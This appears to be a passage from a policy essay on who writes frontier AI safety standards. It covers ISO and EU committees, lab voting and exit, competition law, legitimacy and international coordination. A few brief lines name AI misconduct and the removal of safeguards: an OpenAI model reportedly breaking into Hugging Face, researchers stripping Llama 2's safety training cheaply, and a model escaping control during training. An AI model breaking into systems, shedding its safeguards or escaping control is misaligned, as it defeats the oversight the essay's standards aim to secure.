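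The number of participants is a crude measure of influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies, which vote on European drafts. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although they had to present their national body's agreed position.

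Companies do not hold every important post. An organisation for small businesses runs the working group on risk and quality management, and a trade union federation leads the group that tries to widen participation.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard for which several labs already hold certificates, is better evidence of what companies can achieve. According to an expert who sat on both the ISO and European committees, large technology companies pushed for it to become the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the ISO text and was also editing the European one. But ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert feared that the ISO definition would let firms weigh those rights against profit.

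The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and the companies lost. The European Commission ruled the ISO standard unsuitable, and the committee went through it line by line, keeping only what fitted the law. Having many people on the committee had let the companies determine the starting point but not the result. It also mattered that a public authority would check the final text.

The same expert described the second kind of failure. An ISO text can contain requirements, which a firm must meet to comply, or recommendations, which it may ignore. "Requirements cost industry a lot of money," the expert said, so companies lobbied for recommendations instead, and often got them.

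### A vote among six labs

Suppose six labs want a common safety rule and can measure its strictness with a number. The strictest rules they would accept are 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Each lab votes for any rule up to its own limit, and the group adopts the strictest rule that passes.

If all six have to agree, they get a rule of 2, because the most reluctant lab can veto anything stricter. If four votes out of six are enough, they get 5, which the labs with limits of 5, 6, 7 and 9 accept. Under ISO's voting rules they would get 4, because a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it.

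The majority result assumes that the two outvoted labs obey. In a voluntary body they can resign, which may make the others less willing to accept strict rules, because a careful lab loses more business when its competitors are free to be careless. Suppose each lab that leaves lowers the limit of every remaining lab by one point. With a rule of 5, the labs with limits of 2 and 4 leave first. The remaining limits fall by two, to 3, 4, 5 and 7, so two more labs leave, and then the last two follow.

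| Strictness of the rule | Labs that stay if limits are fixed | Labs that stay if each exit lowers the others' limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

A majority that expected this would settle for 3, which is only slightly stricter than the rule that needed everyone's consent. Majority voting therefore does little by itself to make rules stricter when members can easily leave.

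Making it harder for labs to leave has the opposite effect. If each lab would lose so many customers by leaving that it would accept a rule three points stricter to stay, the lowest limit rises from 2 to 5, and even a unanimous vote produces a rule of 5. FINRA can adopt rules that some brokers dislike because brokers can't resign from it and stay in business.

The numbers are invented, but the effect of one lab's exit on the others is realistic. Anthropic's promises to delay a dangerous model already depend on what its competitors do, so if a careless lab refused a standard, a careful one could leave too. The example assumes that a stricter rule is a better one. In practice, a strict rule may add expense without improving safety, and the reluctant lab may be the only one that recognizes this.

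### Rival forest labels

Firms that dislike a standard can also set up their own. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with a third of the votes each. Many forest companies and landowners did not want rules from a body in which they could be outvoted. The American forest and paper industry's trade association adopted its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in 1994. In 1999, European forest owners founded a scheme now called PEFC, which recognises national programmes, including the American one. Considerably more land is certified under PEFC's schemes than under the FSC.

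At first the American industry programme looked like a weak rival to the FSC, because companies reported on their own compliance. But in 1998 it introduced outside audits, which were optional at first, and it later gave control of its standard to a board that included conservation groups. The FSC also made concessions, such as creating a label for products that mix certified wood with other wood, which made it easier for large manufacturers to take part.

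In a 2010 study of the American schemes, the sociologist Christine Overdevest argued that public comparison had pushed the industry's standard upwards. Campaign groups published the differences between the labels. Home Depot promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood, after a long campaign against its sale of timber from old forests. A weak label was less useful to a timber company once its biggest customers might be criticised for accepting it.

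Stricter schemes, such as the BBBOnLine privacy seal and c:cure, did badly when nobody compared schemes. Most website visitors did not know what a privacy seal required, so sites had little reason to choose a stricter one.

Competition can therefore raise standards if somebody publicises the differences between them and important buyers respond. Some of this publicity already exists in frontier AI, where researchers and journalists compare the labs' safety frameworks in detail, but few buyers look beyond the product they are paying for. A stricter standard also does not guarantee better results, as the study of certified forests in Mexico showed.

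### How the labs could get both failures at once

The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would turn their existing commitments into common standards. Those standards could cover less than some of the companies' own commitments do, even if no one argues for weak rules. If the authority covered only the dangers for which all three companies already have thresholds, it would leave out cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A two-thirds vote would add cyberattacks, since only Anthropic lacks a threshold for them. Anthropic might well accept one anyway after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

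The same standard could be hard on everybody else. The cheapest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs up to $600,000. That is 0.003% of annual revenue for a lab with $20 billion in revenue, but 12% for a start-up with $5 million. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would solve much of this problem, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on what the model can do would be safer, with help for small developers to pay for the tests.

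Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. A rule that required developers to monitor every user would therefore in effect ban open release. That might be right for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but for a less dangerous model it would mainly benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. It is more useful to ask whether a standard names the harm it is meant to prevent, and lets a developer prove that another method prevents it equally well, than to ask whether the closed labs are sincere. Allied Tube was at least partly sincere in its safety objections to plastic conduit, so sincerity doesn't settle the matter.

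The founders would also have an advantage in drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies as material for the drafts. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. OpenAI, for example, would lose little if a standard required every company to copy its monitoring, while a competitor that had found a cheaper method would have to pay for both.

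Founders could also place a threshold just above their own current models, or just below a rival's. The authority could make this easier to detect by publishing, with each proposed threshold, a list of which existing models fall above and below it. The drafters would then have to explain any suspicious pattern, even though it would not prove capture.

### Competition law and an agreed slowdown

Common rules for testing models or reporting incidents should raise few legal problems, because courts accept that standards often help customers. A promise among competitors to slow down is much riskier, because companies that agree to produce less or release products later may be treated as a cartel, even if they have good intentions.

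In the 1970s, a professional society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding against an antitrust suit by arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and design dangerous structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a private association could not overrule it. Labs that agreed to delay their models because racing was dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

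Competition law can also protect the public from a weak standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The leading AI labs could be doing the same thing if they promised one another not to exceed a common safety standard.

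A lab that pauses by itself, as Anthropic did in November 2026, has made no agreement. The law is less clear on a public offer to pause if competitors do the same, since a regulator might see it as an invitation to collude. The safest way to organise a joint slowdown is through the government. The US Supreme Court confirmed in the Allied Tube case that companies are immune from antitrust liability when they urge the government to restrict competition, so the labs can jointly ask Congress for a limit on the pace of AI development that they could not safely impose themselves. The Defense Production Act, which the government used for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, also gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence.

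In 2004 Congress reduced the legal risk that the Hydrolevel ruling had created for standards bodies. A body that notifies the authorities of its work can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it must be open, balance different interests, and offer due process and appeals. The labs' authority has not yet decided who can join, and it would probably not qualify if its membership were closed. The 2004 law does not protect the companies that take part, so it would not have helped Allied Tube.

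### Expertise and the vote

The best argument for letting labs write the rules is that they know most about the subject. Campaigners asked the European Commission to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee. The Commission replied that these rules would keep AI developers off the committee and deprive it of "much needed technical industry expertise". It added that private companies will be the main users of the standards.

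The Commission is right that a committee without developers would write bad standards. An outsider might not know that a test is easy to cheat, or that a control would break the system it is meant to protect. But developers can explain these problems without having a vote. Outsiders can also challenge developers on technical questions, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic over an early-warning threshold.

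Giving outsiders votes changes the result directly. Suppose three independent members, who would accept any of the rules in the example, joined the six labs. If a rule then needed six of the nine votes, the outsiders and the labs with limits of 6, 7 and 9 could pass a rule of 6 instead of 5. But outside votes also give reluctant labs another reason to leave, so giving outsiders votes works best where labs have a lot to lose by leaving. The FSC's chambers offer further protection. If a timber company recruited 230 friends into the economic chamber, the chamber would still have only a third of the votes.

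Consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses each have an officially recognised organisation in European standard-setting, but these organisations can't vote. The EU gives ANEC, the consumer body, an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' body €366,000 for their work on all standards, of which AI is a small part. The trade unions' funding might pay for a handful of specialists, while a large technology company can send several to one committee. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. Neutral funding helps only if it is enough for people to draft standards, not just attend meetings.

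An easier remedy is to publish disagreements. If the lab with a limit of 7 had to accept a rule of 3, it could publicly explain what the rule left out, and buyers and legislators could use that explanation. Minutes that recorded who asked to turn a requirement into a recommendation would also embarrass companies that say one thing in public and another in committee. Some participants would speak less freely, but a company that wants its text to have legal force should expect to defend it in public.

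Europe is still some way from this. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the EU's highest court had required access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. The European Commission had argued that working papers are not part of the law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In November, the Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

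A public floor is the strongest of these remedies because labs cannot opt out of it. If the law sets a minimum of 4 in the six-lab example, the lab with a limit of 2 has to comply, and its veto can only block rules stricter than 4. The other labs no longer have to worry that this lab will undercut them by ignoring the rule.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to produce adequate standards. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want it to prepare these through a more open process, alongside the standards bodies' work. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no such plans, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It has at least shown that it can judge the standards,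 since about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail.

Legislators can also set minimum requirements too low. A company that can no longer pack a standards committee may spend its money on lobbying the legislature instead, which competition law does not restrict.

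## Who has a say and where the rules stop

A legal minimum binds only companies within the legislature's jurisdiction. Elsewhere, a standard depends on firms and governments accepting rules they may have had no part in writing. ISO can point out that each country has one vote, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to give a ministry in Seoul or a developer in Beijing another reason to follow a standard they wrote.

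### What makes a private rule-maker legitimate

Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. A well-run body can lack sociological legitimacy simply because foreigners distrust its founders.

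Private bodies can base their claim to set rules on participation, fair procedure or good results. The FSC relies heavily on participation and gives environmental and social groups two thirds of its votes. ISO stresses procedure and requires drafters to answer each national body's objections. Underwriters Laboratories relied on results. Insurers and city inspectors accepted its label on electrical fittings because the testing was useful to them, although householders had no vote.

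Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?*, examined bodies like the FSC that enforce their rules through buyers, and described three phases. In the first, firms join because it pays. In the second, the body tries to attract reluctant firms, either by weakening its rules or by getting campaigners and customers to press harder. It reaches the third, political legitimacy, only when its members treat it as the proper place to settle disputes, even when a decision goes against them. The labs' planned authority would begin in the first phase, and its first real test would come when one of its rulings delayed a founding lab's model.

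A standards body also has to satisfy several audiences at once. Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* examines regulators that operate across borders without a legal mandate. Because they rely on voluntary compliance, they need acceptance more than a government agency does. But a change that wins over one group may alienate another. If an AI standards body gave foreign governments seats on its board, the EU might trust it more and the White House less. If it published its evidence in full, researchers would be pleased, but the labs might stop sharing confidential information. Black offers no general solution, and argues that proposals for reform are likely to fail if they ignore these conflicts.

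Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, adds that the test of a body's legitimacy depends on which communities have to accept its authority and what they already consider proper. Engineers may accept an expert committee for a plug or a file format, but they are less likely to speak for everyone on how much risk of a catastrophe the public should bear.

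### Whether good results can replace participation

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, called participation "input" legitimacy and good results "output" legitimacy. On this view, people may accept rules they did not choose if the rules solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt, another EU scholar, later added "throughput", the quality of the procedure in between. She argued that more input can make up for less output, and vice versa, but that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Corrupt or biased procedure, however, can discredit a body that does well on both.

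The case for judging safety rules by their results is strong in an emergency. If a safeguard stops someone from making a pathogen, the people it protects lose little by not having voted on it. Negotiating the details with every country could take years, and many of the participants would lack the expertise to improve them.

In aviation, many countries long relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to judge the safety of American airliners because its record was good. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and many other countries did the same before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The European regulator later made its own assessment before letting the aircraft fly again. Foreign regulators could withdraw their trust quickly because the failure was obvious and they had their own experts.

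An AI standards body would have much less evidence of good results, because the disasters it is meant to prevent are so rare. People would also disagree about what counts as a good result, since a threshold that prevents some misuse may also delay a medicine or keep a useful model from a poor country. Good results can therefore justify leaving the details of a test to specialists, but they only weakly justify letting three companies decide how much danger is acceptable.

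Buchanan and Keohane take a position between the two. They ask that an institution provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, be honest about its own rules, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it. They do not require global democracy, which they consider unavailable. The labs' authority could pass the benefits test at first because no better body is ready, but the case for it would weaken if governments created a competent public one.

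### Six principles for international standards

In 2000 the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for developing international standards. A standard that follows them is more likely to count as an international standard in trade disputes like the one over tuna labels.

| Principle | What it asks | ISO | The labs' planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Early notice of new work, time to comment and prompt publication | Announces its work, but keeps many committee papers private and sells most finished texts | No published procedure |
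| Openness | Membership open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members at every stage | One national body per country, though some hold limited memberships | Membership undecided |
| Impartiality and consensus | No favoured supplier, country or region, and an effort to reconcile opposing views | Equal national votes, but large companies can join several delegations | Three American suppliers are designing it |
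| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet real needs, keep up with technology and don't distort competition | Broad expertise, but about three years per standard | Close to the technology, but its rules could favour closed models |
| Coherence | No duplication of other international bodies' work | Shares its AI committee with IEC and co-operates with European bodies | No announced division of work with ISO or IEC |
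| Development dimension | Practical help for developing countries to take part | Training and a committee on developing countries' needs | No announced programme |

ISO does better than the labs' authority on five of the six criteria. The exception is effectiveness, because speed matters so much in AI that the labs' authority could be more useful despite its other faults. The authority could at least narrow the gap before it starts work by publishing a work programme and allowing 60 days for comments, which would take very little effort. Opening the membership and giving up control of the vote would be harder for the founders but would make the most difference abroad.

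李 reports that some people fear the authority will create a barrier to entry and that developers of open models will find it hard to take part in writing the standards. If the authority excluded them, it would fail on both openness and impartiality, even if all its tests were technically sound.

### Paying to read the rules

ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, for about 200 Swiss francs. That is a trivial sum for a frontier lab, but a journalist, small charity or student who wants to check what a certificate means may not pay it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out that these sales help fund ISO and IEC, and that paywalls are hard to reconcile with treating standards as a public good.

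Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal materials online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It had already held in the Irish Asphalt case that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and it reasoned that people must therefore be able to find out what they require. It concluded that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

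The court's reasoning applies to harmonised standards, so it should cover those for high-risk systems under the AI Act, but not ISO/IEC 42001 in its ordinary form. The court did not abolish copyright in standards or order ISO to open its catalogue. ISO and IEC have since gone to court to challenge the Commission's release of harmonised standards that contain their text. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that governments had incorporated into law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

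Standards bodies reply that someone has to pay for the work. Selling standards gives ISO income that does not come directly from the companies it writes rules for. A consortium can give its text away because its members pay, but those members may then expect more influence. Public funding would avoid both problems if governments were willing to provide it.

The labs' authority would probably publish its standards for free, as the labs do with their safety frameworks. Secrecy would be a bigger problem with its tests. If the authority withheld them from developers, as Hassabis proposes for his standards body, a foreign company could fail a test that its competitors' organization had set and that it was not allowed to read. The authority could publish its methods and old tests, and let independent reviewers from several countries inspect the current ones.

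### Allies and the September call

Nguyen and colleagues predict that the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan will be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start, partly for commercial reasons. American models compete abroad with cheaper ones built to other countries' standards, and a certificate that foreigners respect would help the American models sell.

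Hassabis presents his plan as a starting point for shared international standards, and he briefed European officials before publishing it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But advance notice gives European governments much less influence than a vote would.

On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which is available on the Finnish president's website. The appeal asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access. It asks governments to co-ordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

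The first list had signatories from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and by 25 September Perspektif counted 26 in *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were on the first list, so this was more than a European project. Britain, Japan and South Korea were not on it, so it is poor evidence of what their governments wanted.

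The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the larger gap was the absence of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same meeting, French president Emmanuel Macron said countries must be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors".

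The signatories can still influence the labs through their markets. They could agree on what an auditor's report must contain and require one before buying a model or allowing its sale. This would be harder than issuing a joint statement, because each government would have to change its own rules and accept some of the drawbacks of refusing a popular product.

Some specialists want these countries to build frontier models too. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, but argues that a partnership of other countries could still produce competitive models. Success would give them expertise and a stronger claim to help write the rules, but it would also add another developer competing to build frontier models.

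### China's own rules

Chinese institutions already have their own frontier safety documents. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. Google DeepMind later made a similar division between tracked and critical levels. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published an AI safety governance framework in 2024. The second version, published in September 2025, covers the loss of human control and models that help people make weapons.

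TC260 also writes rules that companies find hard to reject. In 2024 it published security requirements for generative AI services, which Chinese regulators use to decide whether to allow a service's public release. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The forbidden content includes political speech the government dislikes. A European regulator could accept a Chinese laboratory's result on biological weapons without accepting the whole Chinese definition of a safe model.

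More recent work suggests that Chinese and Western specialists agree on a good deal. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) came from a project that Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and BSI in Britain. For risks that could cause widespread and irreversible harm, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. A frontier lab in California would probably recommend much the same measures. However, the document does not represent the position of any country or institution, so it does not show that the Chinese government would accept foreign inspectors.

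A standard's national origin may cause more trouble than its technical content. ISO and IEC's AI committee has worked across the divide between the United States and China. It held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, with an American secretariat and a chairman who worked for Huawei. An authority founded by three American companies would have to earn the same acceptance while the US government was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

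### Countries without a frontier lab

Most countries have no frontier developer to send to a standards committee. A poor country's national body may have an equal vote at ISO but no AI specialist to read the drafts, and it may struggle to afford international meetings. Its vote then gives the country's citizens little influence. Black notes that critics accuse many international standard-setters of neglecting developing countries for similar reasons.

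Codex, the food standards body, offers a partial remedy. Since the early 2000s, a trust fund run by two UN agencies has helped officials from poorer countries attend Codex meetings, and it later began helping those countries build their own expertise. A similar fund for AI standards could pay for analysts as well as travel, since a delegate without staff can do little more than agree to text that others wrote.

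Some African officials want to do their own assessments. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that a new centre in Eswatini aims to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments. The centre is unlikely to have the computers to test the largest models for every dangerous ability. But it could test for things American testers might never check, such as how a model performs in local languages or whether a safeguard that works in English fails in siSwati.

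Many countries that have specialists still lack basic institutions. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A global standard could require developers to report accidents to the national authority, but many countries have no suitable office to receive the reports.

### Models that nobody can recall

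A certifier can withdraw its certificate from an open-weight model, but neither it nor the developer can recall the model as a manufacturer would recall a dangerous toaster. The developer has published the model's weights, the parameters that determine how it behaves, so users can copy the files, run them on their own machines and alter them. In 2023 researchers including Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research showed that they could remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

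A certificate for an open model has to rest on checks made before release, because nobody can make every user install a fix once the weights are public. The tester should try to remove the safeguards and then measure what the altered model can do, since somebody will probably release such a version. The developer could also release the model in stages, starting with selected researchers. After the weights are public, the standard can still require warnings and advice about new dangers.

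Open models also limit how long rules for closed ones stay effective. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lagged behind the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. If that lag still held, an open model with the hacking abilities that OpenAI reported in Astra on 1 September 2026 would appear between February 2027 and July 2028. Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that today's dangerous cyber capabilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, could be in open models within 18 months, which falls within that range.

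These dates are rough, because the lag may have shrunk since 2024 and benchmarks do not measure hacking ability perfectly. But even five months would be useful if governments and software companies used the time to fix the flaws the closed model had found. A safety standard could require the leading labs to share those flaws with the people who can fix them. The delay would help much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer to arrange than a software update.

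### How global the rules need to be

A "global" rule can be one that the few companies at the frontier follow wherever they work, or one that every state and developer follows. The first would be far easier to achieve. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build most of the world's large airliners, so good rules for both protect passengers even in countries that have never designed an aircraft. Similarly, the newest dangers in AI appear first at the few companies that can afford to train the most capable models. If those companies prevented theft, monitored their internal systems and stopped at an agreed threshold, people everywhere would benefit.

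A small group can also revise its rules quickly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. It rates the mostly Western governments that signed the 2024 Seoul declaration high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It gives a committee open to all countries the opposite ratings. A group that includes the United States and China rates high on expertise and in between on speed and legitimacy. The paper proposes that the Seoul signatories set safety thresholds, and that the group with China write standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents.

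Those who want wider rules can reply that frontier abilities don't stay within a few companies. Better methods and cheaper chips let more developers reach each level of ability, and open weights let people use it without training a model. States can also use models in ways that no company standard covers. Labs outside the agreement could undercut those inside it, as in the six-lab example. Under a narrow agreement, billions of people would have to accept a risk chosen by companies they can't vote out or, in most cases, regulate.

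Whether rules for the leading developers are enough depends on the danger. They could address most of the risk that a new model escapes its developer's control during training, because only those developers have such a model. They would not be enough for abilities that many people can copy a year later. Countries would then also need better defences, and rules for whoever releases or hosts the copies. Even rules limited to the leading developers have to cover any Chinese developer at or near the frontier, so an agreement among three American companies would not be enough.

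Governments might start with agreements narrower than a complete safety standard. At the UN in September, Amodei proposed limited agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify what others were doing. The United States and China are already parties to a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it has no formal system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.
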